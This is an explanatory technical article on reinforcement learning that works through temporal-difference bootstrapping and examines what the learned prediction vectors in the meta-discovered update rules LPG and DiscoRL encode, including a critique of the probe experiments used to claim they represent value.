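# What learned predictions and bootstrapping targets encode in discovered reinforcement learning algorithms

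## Predictions, targets and bootstrapping in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent acts in an environment such as a maze or a video game, receives a number as its reward after each action, and changes its behaviour to increase the total. An update rule turns this experience into adjustments of the agent's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. For most of the field's history, people have written update rules by hand. In two recent systems, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG, 2020) and DiscoRL (2025), the update rule is a neural network that was itself trained. It trains agents to make predictions, among other things, but no person decided what those predictions should be about, so their meaning is harder to identify than that of an ordinary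 agent's predictions.

### Return and value

At each time step the agent is in some state s, say a square of a maze, and chooses an action a. Its policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The environment then produces a reward r, which is a single number, and a next state s′. A dull move now may open the way to a large reward later, so the theory works with the return, the sum of all rewards from the present on, with distant ones scaled down:

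G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9 the third reward has a weight of 0.81, and at γ = 0 only the next reward counts.

The value of a state, v(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows a given policy. Value depends on the policy as well as the state. In a maze, for example, a square near the exit has a low value under a policy that always turns the wrong way. The action value q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. An agent with good estimates of action values can improve its policy by favouring actions with higher values, which is the main reason so many algorithms learn values.

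### Learning an estimate from a later estimate

One way to learn v(s) is to wait until an episode ends, add up what the agent actually received after visiting s, and move the estimate towards that sum. Methods of this kind go by the name of Monte Carlo methods. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, set out an alternative that compares successive predictions with each other. Its simplest form, temporal-difference (TD) learning, makes this change after every step:

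v(s) ← v(s) + α[r + γv(s′) − v(s)]

The update moves the current estimate towards the target, r + γv(s′). The bracketed term is the gap between the target and the estimate, and the step size α sets how much of that gap to close. The γv(s′) part of the target is itself a guess, since v(s′) is the agent's own estimate for the next state. Bootstrapping means building a target partly from one's own later predictions.

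In a chain of three states, the agent always moves from A to B, from B to C, and from C to the end of the episode. The only reward is 1, on leaving C. The discount factor γ is 0.9, the step size α is 0.5, and all value estimates start at 0. In the first episode, the steps out of A and B change nothing, because the reward and the next state's estimate are both 0. On leaving C, the target is 1, so v(C) rises to 0.5. In the second episode, the step out of B has the target 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so v(B) rises to 0.225. The estimate for A first changes in the third episode.

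| After episode | v(A) | v(B) | v(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| In the limit | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The agent never receives a reward on leaving A. A's value estimate rises because B's has risen, and B's rises because C's has, so the increase moves back along the chain by one state per episode.

A Monte Carlo learner would have moved all three estimates in the first episode, so bootstrapping is slower on this chain. However, bootstrapping can update estimates before the outcome is known. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives the example of a driver who expects a 30-minute trip home but, after 25 minutes, is stuck on the highway and expects to need another 25. A TD learner can immediately move the original estimate from 30 towards 50 minutes, while a Monte Carlo learner has to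 wait until the driver gets home.

In larger problems, a neural network with parameters θ replaces the table, and the estimate becomes v(s; θ). The target now depends on θ too, but TD methods treat it as a fixed number when they compute how a change in θ would alter the estimate. The lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* explain that, as a result, the update does not follow the true gradient of any error and can diverge under some conditions. It still converges reliably in several important cases, and it usually learns faster.

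### The target fixes what the prediction means

The zeros at the start of the chain example were not estimates of anything. They became estimates of value because of the target. TD learning stops changing the numbers, on average, only when every state satisfies

v(s) = E[r + γv(s′)]

where E stands for the average over whatever chance enters the next step. This is the Bellman equation, and for γ below 1 the value function is its only solution. Anyone who knows the target can therefore work out what the prediction will mean once learning has settled, without looking at the agent. (Before that the meaning is looser: after two episodes v(A) is still 0, and only its target connects that 0 with value.)

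The same update can learn to predict signals unrelated to reward. If the signal replacing the reward is 1 on leaving B and 0 otherwise, the predictions on the same chain settle at 0.9 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, which is a discounted forecast of passing through B. If the signal is 1 on every step and γ = 1, they settle at 3, 2 and 1, the number of steps left from each state.

Predictions of this kind are general value functions, each defined by a cumulant (the signal to add up), a discount factor and a policy. In *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks*, Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues (2019) describe a value function as a question together with its answer. In these terms, the cumulant, discount factor and policy specify the question, and the trained prediction is an approximate answer.

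Successor features apply the idea to several signals at once. A vector of features φ describes each step, and ψ(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of φ under the policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, φ·w, then the action value is ψ·w. An agent that has learned ψ can therefore compute the value of its policy on a new task, as *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) explains. In the chain, φ can have one entry per state, equal to 1 while the agent is there and 0 otherwise. The successor features of A are then (1, 0.9, 0.81). The weights (0, 0, 1) represent a reward on leaving C and yield 0.81, the value in the table. If the reward moves to B, the weights (0, 1, 0) yield 0.9 with no further learning, because the target for ψ doesn't include reward. With one feature per state, this is Dayan's successor representation of 1993, which *Successor Features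 for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extended to continuous spaces. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy* (2022) adds that any TD algorithm can learn successor features.

### Predictions that are distributions

A prediction can describe a whole distribution of returns. Suppose one state leads to a return of exactly 1, and another to a return of 0 or 2 with equal chance. Both have the value 1, so a learner that stores only the average cannot tell them apart. Distributional reinforcement learning also stores the spread, usually as a categorical distribution. The designer assigns a possible return to each of a set of bins, and the agent learns to put a probability on each bin. The agent can still bootstrap by replacing each possible return x at the next state with r + γx at the present one, then moving its predicted distribution towards the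 result.

DiscoRL's agents keep a conventional value estimate alongside their learned predictions, and they also store this estimate as a probability distribution. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) describes the distribution as covering 601 bins, numbered from −300 to 300. A formula first compresses the value, so that 8, for instance, becomes 2.008. The target then places a probability of 0.992 on bin 2 and 0.008 on bin 3, which gives an average of 2.008. Undoing the compression gives back 8, so the method preserves values that fall between bins.

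In both of these uses, a person has assigned a number to every bin. LPG keeps the format, with agents that output a probability for each of 30 categories, but no category stands for a particular return. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, say that the success of distributional methods partly inspired this choice. Robert Lange's survey *Meta-Policy Gradients* makes the same connection and points out that a target distribution carries a more detailed learning signal than an expected value does.

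### Learning the update rule

An update rule can have adjustable parameters of its own, written η. Learning then runs in two loops. In the inner loop an agent acts and the rule changes the agent's parameters θ, with η held fixed. In the outer loop a training process changes η so that agents which learn under the rule earn more reward. A lifetime is one agent's learning from initialisation to reset or the end of training, and discovery is the outer process, which spans many lifetimes. For LPG, Oh and colleagues write the aim of discovery as

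η* = arg max E[G]

where G is the return that an agent achieves at the end of its lifetime, and the average runs over environments and over agents' initial parameters. The formula has no term for the accuracy of any prediction.

The outer loop in both systems uses the meta-gradient, which is the gradient of the agents' later return with respect to η, computed through the agents' own updates. By the chain rule, it is the product of the effect of the updated parameters on return and the effect of η on the updated parameters. For example, suppose an agent has a single parameter θ, currently 0, and its return is 1 − (θ − 1)², which is highest at θ = 1. The change in θ estimated from experience is 2, and the update rule applies a fraction η of it. With η = 0.1, the agent moves to θ = 0.2 and gets a return of 0.36. At θ = 0.2, the return rises by 1.6 per unit of θ, and θ rises by 2 per unit of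 η, so the meta-gradient is 1.6 × 2 = 3.2 and η should increase. An outer step of size 0.05 raises η to 0.26. An agent that starts again from θ = 0 then reaches θ = 0.52 and gets a return of 0.77.

When the rule is a neural network, software repeats this calculation for every weight, back through a series of agent updates. A target for a prediction changes the prediction first, and improves behaviour only later, if the rule has come to use that prediction when it changes the policy. A meta-gradient that stopped after one update would miss this benefit. Longer series take more memory, because the calculation has to store a copy of the agent's parameters for each update, so LPG uses a sliding window shorter than a lifetime. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several approaches, including alternatives to meta-gradients such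 as evolutionary search and having a language model propose the algorithm as code.

Researchers gradually gave up control of the learning rule. In 2018 Xu and colleagues used meta-gradients to tune the discount factor and a parameter that sets how heavily the target relies on bootstrapping. A year later Veeriah and colleagues let a network produce the cumulants, and on Atari games the discounts too. Ordinary TD learning still trained the resulting predictions, so each was known to estimate a discounted sum of some signal, even though nobody chose the signal. LPG and DiscoRL don't guarantee even this, because a network produces the target directly.

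Oh and colleagues discovered LPG on small grid worlds and short chains of states. It could then train agents on Atari games, which they had not used to discover it.

DiscoRL is a larger system from the same laboratory, Google DeepMind. In *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) report that it matches or beats the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks. Its two main rules are Disco57, discovered on 57 Atari games, and Disco103, discovered on those games and two harder suites of environments.

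The meta-network, which produces the targets, starts with random weights, so its targets are useless at first. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) ran DiscoRL's discovery procedure at small scale on sixteen artificial games. He trained new agents with the meta-network's targets and scored them on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the result of DQN, a standard algorithm with a hand-written target of reward plus next-state value. On each of three groups of games, agents that learned from the untrained meta-network averaged within 0.01 of random play. After 225 million steps of discovery, the targets had become useful, and the group averages were between 0.88 and 0.98, though DQN still did better on most games.

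In DQN, the formula for the target shows what the prediction means. LPG and DiscoRL have no such formula. Their targets come from a network whose weights were adjusted during discovery to raise agents' return, which leaves open what their predictions mean.

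## How a prediction with no assigned meaning acquires one

A new agent's prediction y is a list of arbitrary numbers, and under LPG or DiscoRL it moves towards whatever target the meta-network produces. It acquires a meaning during discovery if the targets start tracking some feature of the agent's situation and the meta-network also starts using the resulting predictions to change the policy. This mechanism is easier to follow in LPG, the simpler system.

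### The parts of LPG

For each state, an LPG agent outputs the policy π and a list y of probabilities for 30 unlabelled categories. A softmax function produces y by turning a list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1.

The agent acts for 20 steps and then updates its parameters. For every step of this trajectory, Oh and colleagues feed the meta-network six inputs:

[r, d, γ, π(a|s), y(s), y(s′)]

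The discovered update rule takes as input the reward, a flag for the end of an episode, the discount factor, the policy's probability for the action taken, and the predictions for the current and next states. It does not receive the agent's observations or the set of available actions, so a rule discovered on grid worlds can also train an agent on an Atari game.

The meta-network is an LSTM, a recurrent neural network that carries a memory from one input to the next. It processes the trajectory backward, so its memory at each step holds information about later rewards and predictions, and the target for that step can depend on them. The memory resets at the end of an episode.

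Most training episodes last between 20 and 2,000 steps, so a 20-step trajectory usually ends before the episode does. Any information the meta-network receives about later rewards must then come from the agent's predictions, especially the prediction for the trajectory's final state.

For each step the meta-network outputs π̂, which is a single number, and ŷ, which is a distribution over the 30 categories. The agent's parameters then move in the direction

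Δθ ∝ E[π̂ ∇log π(a|s) − α_y ∇KL(y(s) ‖ ŷ)]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. The first term raises the probability of the action taken if π̂ is positive and lowers it if π̂ is negative. The second term moves y towards ŷ, with a weight of α_y. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log[P(x)/Q(x)]

The sum is over the categories and is 0 only when P and Q are equal. The formula allows, but does not require, π̂ to be the gap r + γv(s′) − v(s) and ŷ to be some encoding of r + γv(s′). With that choice, this would be close to a standard actor-critic algorithm, in which a learned value function guides the policy.

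Before the predictions enter the LSTM, a small embedding network with 16 hidden units reduces y(s) and y(s′) to one number each. If the embedding maps two predictions to the same number, they produce the same targets and the same π̂ in that update, even if most of their 30 entries differ. A probe with access to all 30 entries can therefore recover information that does not affect the update.

### Why y gains meaning only indirectly

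An agent picks its actions from π, and y plays no part in the choice. In nine of LPG's 15 training environments the agent is simply a table with separate entries for π and y in each state, so a change in y leaves the policy exactly as it was. (Where the agent is a neural network, training y can also alter layers that the policy depends on.) For y to affect what the agent does, its new value has to enter the meta-network in a later update and change π̂ there. The influence of a target ŷ on return is then a product of four effects:

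(ŷ on y) × (y on a later π̂) × (π̂ on the policy) × (the policy on return)

If any factor is zero, the meta-gradient along this route is zero too. This makes the start of discovery difficult, because the meta-gradient gives no useful signal for improving ŷ until π̂ depends on y in a useful way, and there is little to gain from that dependence until y carries information about the state. The computations of π̂ and ŷ both start from random weights and have to improve together.

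LPG's meta-gradient runs through five agent updates, enough for one to change y and a later one to use it.

Oh and colleagues trained conventional value functions in LPG's outer loop to make the meta-gradient less noisy. These functions help to estimate how good an agent's policy has become, but LPG has no access to them, either as an input to the meta-network or as a target for y.

### Regularisers and what removing them did

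Oh and colleagues found discovery very hard and unstable in this form, and they attributed the trouble mainly to the need to learn a meaning for the predictions and a use for them at once. They added four regularisers, which are extra terms in the objective for η:

- a bonus for the entropy of the policy, with weight 0.01 or 0.02
- a bonus for the entropy of y, with weight 0.001
- a penalty on the square of π̂, with weight 0.001
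- a penalty on the squared length of ŷ, also with weight 0.001

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, so the two bonuses favour rules whose agents don't become certain of their actions and predictions too early. The penalties, known as L2 regularisation, are meant to prevent overly aggressive updates. All four terms shape the meta-network during discovery but are not part of the loss that an agent minimises.

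The entropy bonus on y and the penalty on the squared length of ŷ both favour flatter distributions. The squared length of a distribution over 30 categories is 1 when one category has all the probability and 1/30 when all categories are equally likely, so the penalty is smallest when the probability is spread evenly. A spread-out y in a trained agent may partly reflect these two terms, so it is weak evidence that the agent's future is uncertain.

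Oh and colleagues repeated discovery without individual components and tracked the average return over the 15 training environments. One variant dropped the entropy bonus on y, and another dropped both L2 penalties. A third removed the softmax, so that y became a list of 30 unrestricted numbers, and replaced the KL divergence with squared error. All three did worse than full LPG, and training tended to be very unstable. The same happened when they fixed the agents' learning rates and prediction weights instead of adjusting them for each environment.

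They also tested LPG-V, in which ordinary TD learning supplies a value function and the meta-network learns only how to update the policy. Discovery of LPG-V was stable without any regularisers but produced a worse rule. This stability fits their explanation that the instability comes from leaving the meaning of y open. However, the ablations measured return, which provides little evidence about what y encodes. A rule discovered without the softmax might have produced a different kind of prediction or a poorly learned version of the same one.

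### What DiscoRL adds

DiscoRL keeps LPG's basic design and gives the agent five outputs. The developer asystemoffields, in *disco-torch*, a reimplementation of the Disco103 rule, lists their sizes:

| Output | Size | Source of the target | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| π(s), the policy | one probability per action | meta-network | how the agent acts |
| y(s) | 600 entries | meta-network | free |
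| z(s, a) | 600 entries for each action | meta-network | free |
| q(s, a) | 601 bins for each action | Retrace, a hand-written formula | action value |
| p(s, a), the auxiliary policy prediction | for each action, one probability per next action | policy at the next state | the agent's next policy |

The loss, which the agent's updates reduce, adds up the mismatch between each output and its target. Leaving out the weight on each term, it is

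L = D(π, π̂) + D(y, ŷ) + D(z, ẑ) + D(q, q̂) + D(p, p̂)

where D is a KL divergence. In LPG π̂ was a number that scaled the policy update, but here it is a full distribution over actions, and the policy moves towards it as the predictions move towards theirs.

People fixed the meaning of q by choosing its target. DiscoRL agents learn partly from stored experience, which an earlier version of the policy generated, and Retrace is a method for estimating action values from such data. Working backward through a trajectory, it sets

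q̂(s, a) = r + γ[v(s′) + c(q̂(s′, a′) − q(s′, a′))]

where a′ is the next action in the stored trajectory and v(s′) is the average of q(s′, ·) under the current policy. The coefficient c lies between 0 and 1, and it is small when the current policy is much less likely than the old one to choose a′. At c = 0 the target is just r + γv(s′). A larger c lets rewards from further along the trajectory correct the estimate. Either way, the formula identifies q as an estimate of action value, just as the TD target did for v in the chain of three states.

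Humans also chose the target for p(s, a), which is π(s′), the policy in the next state. This makes p a one-step forecast of the agent's own behaviour.

No such formula exists for y and z. No term in the loss ties y to value, and the label "value prediction vector" in the *disco-torch* table is only a programmer's name for the output. If anything, y is less likely to encode value in DiscoRL than in LPG, whose agents had no other prediction. A DiscoRL agent already estimates action value with q, so discovery may gain more from a y that encodes something else.

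The meta-network in DiscoRL has about 754,000 parameters. As in LPG, an embedding with 16 hidden units reduces each y to one number, and a second embedding does the same for each z. A third embedding processes the policy action by action. A backward LSTM with 256 units receives their outputs, rewards and other signals, and linear layers turn its output into ŷ and ẑ, which have 600 entries each.

A separate recurrent network with 128 units runs on a slower timescale. It receives averages over the whole batch of trajectories once per agent update, and its memory, the lifetime state, persists from one update to the next. This state multiplies the signals in the main network, so the same trajectory can produce different targets early and late in an agent's life. Luo found that, on some small games, agents could handle a narrower range of reward sizes when the state was always zero.

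DiscoRL computes the meta-gradient through 20 agent updates, compared with five in LPG. This gives a target more time to affect the return, though a benefit that appears only after those 20 updates still contributes nothing to the gradient. Differentiating through even 20 updates takes a lot of computation and memory, and Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) needed several techniques to handle it, such as recomputing intermediate results and moving parameters out of the processors' memory until needed.

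The number in a rule's name is the number of environments used to discover it. Disco57 was discovered on Atari games, and Disco103 adds ProcGen, a suite of 16 games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds. Google DeepMind's *DiscoRL* (2025), the public code for the system, includes the weights of Disco103. But Luo notes that the original analyses of what the predictions mean concern Disco57, so outsiders can't download the rule behind the published findings from this code. Discovering a new rule at full scale also takes a lot of experience and computation. According to Gaspard, discovering Disco57 took roughly 34 billion steps of experience, and discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores.

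### The same target formula can carry value or entropy

A smaller prediction shows how little the form of these systems determines. Suppose y has two entries, (u, 1 − u), so that a single number u describes it. Transitions are deterministic, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The meta-network has learned to produce the target

û = (1 − γ)r + γu′

where u′ is the agent's prediction for the next state. The target is a weighted average of two numbers between 0 and 1, so it is always a valid probability. Learning stops when u equals its target in every state, and substituting the equation into itself gives

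u = (1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …) = (1 − γ)v(s)

The prediction is the value of the state, scaled to fit between 0 and 1.

We can now replace r in the target with h(s), the entropy of the policy in the current state, divided by its maximum so that it too lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 when the agent always takes the same action and 1 when all actions are equally likely. With the rest of the formula unchanged, u becomes a discounted forecast of how random the agent's actions will be from this state on.

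The chain from A to B to C, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 on leaving C, can illustrate both. Suppose each state offers two actions with the same effect, and the agent chooses at random in B but always takes the first action in A and C.

| State | Reward r | Entropy h | u as scaled value | u as entropy forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.081 | 0.09 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

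Multiplying the value column by 10 gives 0.81, 0.9 and 1, the values from the earlier table. The two predictions are almost the same in A and B, and someone who looked only at those states could easily mistake one for the other, but they differ enough in C to tell them apart.

Both predictions use the same agent output, loss and kind of bootstrapping. Discovery selects between them based on whether the prediction later helps the policy. Suppose the meta-network computes π̂ as û − u, and the agent in A can also step into a dead end, where u is 0. The current estimate for A is 0.04, and B has its correct scaled value of 0.09. A step to B gives π̂ = 0.9 × 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.041, and a step into the dead end gives −0.04. The agent becomes more likely to move to B, although neither step produced a reward. If every prediction were still 0.5, both steps would give −0.05 and the update would favor neither.

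If the agent predicted entropy instead of value, the same formula for π̂ would steer it towards states where its policy has high entropy. This could help in environments that reward exploration and hurt in others. The choice between such predictions affects the meta-gradient only through the return that agents later earn.

The two systems differ in how directly they could compute the entropy version. LPG's meta-network receives the probability of the chosen action but not those of the other actions. The negative log of that probability, −log π(a|s), equals the entropy when averaged over actions sampled from the policy, but it varies between visits to the same state. DiscoRL's meta-network has an embedding that covers every action, so it can use the whole distribution at once.

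### Coordinate numbers have no meaning across discovery runs

In the two-entry example, a second discovery run might produce a meta-network that swaps the entries, so that y is (1 − u, u). The correlation between the first entry and value would then be perfectly positive in the first run and perfectly negative in the second, even though agents learn exactly the same behaviour under both rules.

The same holds for any number of categories. Suppose the 30 entries are reordered in a trained LPG meta-network by applying any one permutation to both the incoming weights of the embedding's first layer and the outgoing weights that produce ŷ. If an agent's predictions are reordered in the same way, each entry is still multiplied by the same weights, so the embedding gives the same number. The LSTM then receives the same inputs, so π̂ is unchanged and ŷ is the old target in the new order. The KL divergence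 is a sum over categories, so their order does not affect it, nor does it affect the entropy bonus or the L2 penalty. An agent with its own output weights in the new order therefore goes through the same sequence of policies. Random initialisation treats all entries alike, so such an agent is as likely as the original.

Every LPG rule thus has 30! equivalent versions, about 2.7 × 10³², and the random starting weights influence which one a discovery run reaches. In DiscoRL, the entries of y and z can be reordered independently, each in 600! ways. The bins of q cannot be reordered, because each stands for a particular number and swapping two would change the value the distribution represents.

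Entry 7 of y in one run therefore has no special relation to entry 7 in another. Comparing runs requires matching up the entries first or using a measure that ignores their order. The numbering is consistent among agents that learn from the same fixed meta-network weights, because those weights produce entry 7 of the target for all of them.

### How random targets are averaged

In the worked example, each state had one fixed target. Usually a state's target varies between visits because the environment is random or the agent chooses different actions. The prediction then settles on a compromise between these targets, and the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence determines which compromise.

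Suppose a state has the targets (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), each half the time. With the target first, as in KL(ŷ ‖ y), the average loss is lowest at the arithmetic mean of the targets:

y = E[ŷ] = (0.7, 0.3)

With the prediction first, as in KL(y ‖ ŷ), it is lowest where each entry is proportional to the geometric mean of the corresponding target entries:

yᵢ ∝ exp(E[log ŷᵢ])

For the targets (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), the geometric means are √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.67 and √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.22, or (0.75, 0.25) after rescaling to sum to 1. The geometric and arithmetic results differ more when one target gives a category a probability near zero. If the first target were (0.999, 0.001), the arithmetic mean would be about (0.75, 0.25) and the rescaled geometric mean about (0.97, 0.03).

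LPG's update puts the prediction first in the KL divergence, so its agents average their targets geometrically. If the two targets in the example were scaled returns of 0.9 and 0.5, the expected value would be 0.7, but u would settle at 0.75. An entry of y in LPG is therefore not necessarily the expected value of its target, even after learning converges. The rule can still represent an expected value on another scale. When entries are averaged geometrically, the logarithm of the ratio between two entries is averaged arithmetically, so a meta-network that encoded returns in these log-ratios would get correct expectations. A probe might find value more easily from the logarithms of the entries than from the entries themselves.

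The ablated variant of LPG without softmax differed from the original in the format of y, the loss, and how it combined conflicting targets. Its squared-error loss leads to the arithmetic mean of those targets.

In DiscoRL, q averages its targets arithmetically, as an expected return should. Luo gives its loss as the cross-entropy −Σ wⱼ log pⱼ, where w is the target and p is the agent's predicted distribution over bins, and this differs from KL(w ‖ p) only by an amount that the agent's parameters do not affect. For y and z, the description in *disco-torch* mentions a KL divergence against the targets but does not specify the order of its arguments. If the order is the same as for q, an entry of y settles at the average of its targets, but if it follows LPG, the geometric rule applies. The order can be checked in the released code's loss function, and it matters to anyone who wants to treat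 an entry of y or z as an expected quantity.

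## What LPG's predictions reveal about values

Oh and colleagues concluded that y comes to encode a form of value function. That conclusion could mean any of three things, in rising order of strength:

- A probe can decode value from y. Some function g turns y(s) into v(s), and the same g works for every state and every world.
- y contains nothing but value. A probe can decode value, and y also depends on value alone, so that y(s) = f(v(s)) and two states with equal values have equal predictions.
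- y is value in another code. All of the above is true, and the code also holds during learning: ŷ is the coded form of a value target such as r + γv(s′), which makes the agent a TD learner in unusual notation.

In all three claims, v is the value at the discount factor the agent trains with. All three are true of the earlier two-entry prediction of scaled value. If y also had entries that predicted the policy's entropy, a probe could still decode value from y, but the two stronger claims would be false.

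### A map of y in one grid world

Oh and colleagues began by looking at y directly. They took a grid world with objects worth 1 and −1 and a near-optimal policy for it, held the policy's parameters fixed, and let LPG update only y. With the policy fixed, each state has a single true value to compare y with. Neither the world nor its set of actions had appeared during discovery. (The new actions are a milder test than they sound, because LPG never receives the set of actions.)

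Some entries of y became large around the positive rewards, and the large numbers spread to nearby states much as the true values did. Oh and colleagues took this as a sign that LPG trains the agent to predict future rewards and bootstraps from those predictions.

The map is weak evidence because it shows only some of the 30 entries in one world, and the comparison is by eye. Many quantities also look alike under a near-optimal policy. For example, because the agent walks towards positive objects, the squares around them have high values and also get many visits. In *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024) give state visitation as an example of what y could encode beyond value.

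LPG's inputs allow a visit counter. Suppose the meta-network always sets the target for one entry u to û = (1 + u)/2, and the agent moves u all the way to that target. If u starts at 0, it is 0.5 after the state's first update, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third, whatever the rewards. Early in learning, a map of u would also be brightest around the positive objects.

### Decoding values in held-out worlds

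The second test was a regression. Oh and colleagues generated y in the same way for many grid worlds, always with a discount factor of 0.995. They then trained a probe g, a one-layer network with 30 inputs and one output, to predict a state's true value from y(s) alone. They did this for true values at several discount factors from 0.995 down to 0.9, and measured the error on ten grid worlds not used to train the probe.

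"Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms" compares LPG's predictions with those of TD(λ), a form of TD learning whose target blends estimates that bootstrap after different numbers of steps. TD(λ) stores one number per state, the estimated value at a discount factor of 0.995. A second probe, h, was trained to predict the values at the other discount factors from that number.

Oh and colleagues plot the errors over about 300 iterations of policy evaluation, with separate plots for discount factors of 0.995, 0.99, 0.95 and 0.9. The mean squared error is on a logarithmic axis from 0.0001 to 0.1, which corresponds to typical errors of 0.01 to 0.32 in worlds with rewards of 1 and −1. They do not list the final errors as numbers. They describe the probe on y as almost as good as TD(λ) at 0.995 and able to capture the true values at lower discount factors, where the single number from TD(λ)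 was too limited.

A probe can sometimes recover a state's value from predictions about something else. *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions* (2021) reports that a large number of randomly generated predictions is enough to train a network to represent states well. *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning* (2023) reports a similar result for the values of randomly drawn rewards. If a network's outputs identify the state well enough, a probe can learn from them which states are valuable, whatever those outputs predict.

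Two features of the LPG experiment make this unlikely. The agent was a table, so y(s) began as random numbers and changed only when it was updated toward a target. Any information about value in y therefore came from the targets. The held-out worlds also had their objects in different places, so a probe that had learned one world's reward locations, as the weights w do for successor features, would fail in them. One g can work across worlds only if y contains information about the rewards.

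### Why one discounted value cannot give the others

Suppose one state leads to a reward of 1 after ten steps, and another leads to an immediate reward of 0.951. At a discount factor of 0.995, the two states have the same value, because 0.995¹⁰ = 0.951. At 0.9, the delayed reward is worth only 0.349.

| Discount factor | Value of 1 after ten steps | Value of 0.951 now | Lowest possible mean squared error from the value at 0.995 |
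|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.951 | 0.0005 |
| 0.95 | 0.599 | 0.951 | 0.031 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.951 | 0.091 |

TD learning with a discount factor of 0.995 gives both states the value 0.951, so h must give them the same output. If the two states are equally common, h's best estimate for a discount factor of 0.9 is 0.65, halfway between the two true values and 0.3 away from each. The last column gives the resulting error, which rises quickly as the discount factor falls. Objects in these grid worlds are worth 1 or −1, but the same problem can arise there, because a 95.1% chance of an immediate reward of 1 also has the value 0.951.

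*Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (Masset, Tano and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem that a single discounted value confounds the size of a reward with its timing. When there is only one reward, values at two discount factors can separate size from timing. For the delayed reward, the ratio of the two values is 0.349/0.951 = 0.367, which equals (0.9/0.995)¹⁰, so the delay is ten steps and the size is 1. For the immediate reward, the ratio is 1, so the delay is zero. When rewards arrive at several times, more discount factors are needed. In the paper's formulation, the list of values equals a matrix of discount weights multiplied by the list of expected rewards at each future time. With enough discount factors, inverting that relation recovers the whole schedule of rewards.

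This is why the regression is evidence against the claim that y contains only value. If y were a function f of the value v at discount factor 0.995, the two states in the example would have identical predictions, and no probe on y could distinguish them. More generally, g(y) would equal g(f(v)), a function of v, so g could not outperform the best possible h. Oh and colleagues report that g did better at the lower discount factors.

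The argument assumes that h was close to the best possible probe. The paper gives the form of g but not of h, and if h could only rescale and shift its input, its failure would mean little. For example, in a world with a single reward of 1, the value at a discount factor of 0.995 determines the delay until the reward, and the value at 0.9 is roughly the 21st power of the value at 0.995. A flexible probe could learn that curve, but a linear probe would fit it badly.

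Small errors in the TD(λ) estimate could also have made h less accurate. On the same curve, a change of 0.01 in the value at 0.995 corresponds to about two steps of delay, so an estimate that is off by 0.01 around 0.951 could imply anything from 0.28 to 0.43 at a discount factor of 0.9, where the true value is 0.349. This sensitivity, rather than missing information, may explain some of the gap between the probes. But y would then have to encode the same value more precisely than the TD(λ) estimate does, and at 0.995 the probe on y was slightly less accurate than TD(λ).

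### Thirty numbers against one

The difference in size between y, which has 30 entries, and TD(λ), which has one, cannot explain the result by itself, because 30 copies of the value at a discount factor of 0.995 would be no more useful to a probe than one. Masset and colleagues controlled for the number of inputs in their own experiment, on a track of 15 states where a reward's size and position varied between episodes. Their decoder always received three values, either at discount factors of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99 or all at whichever one of those discount factors worked best. Only decoders with several different discount factors could reliably estimate the reward's value under hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly.

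The complaint is stronger against the suggestion that LPG found something hand-written methods lack. A distributional learner with 30 bins would match the format of y. It would still confuse a guaranteed reward of 1 after ten steps with a guaranteed 0.951 now, because both give a return of 0.951. But it could distinguish the delayed reward from a 95.1% chance of an immediate 1, whose possible returns are 0 and 1. It might therefore close much of the gap in grid worlds where chance plays a large part. *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns the joint distribution of reward sizes and delays, which would make both distinctions.

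Several TD learners with different discount factors would be an even simpler alternative, and such methods existed before LPG. In *Gamma-Nets*, Sherstan, Dohare and colleagues (2019) trained a single value function that takes the discount factor as an input. Because the reward is the same for every discount factor, they could compute the TD target r + γv(s′; γ) for any number of them after each step. The network predicted signals from a robot arm with lower errors than separately trained predictors at three of the four discount factors tested.

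In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), Fedus, Gelada and colleagues found that learning values over several horizons at once often improved a strong Atari agent. *Separating value functions across time-scales* (2019) splits a long-horizon value into the differences between values at successive discount factors and trains the parts in parallel.

Oh and colleagues did not compare y with any of these. Four TD learners with discount factors of 0.995, 0.99, 0.95 and 0.9 would need only four numbers per state and no probe, and each learner's target would define exactly what its number means. The regression therefore doesn't show that y is a better summary of future reward than one a person could design.

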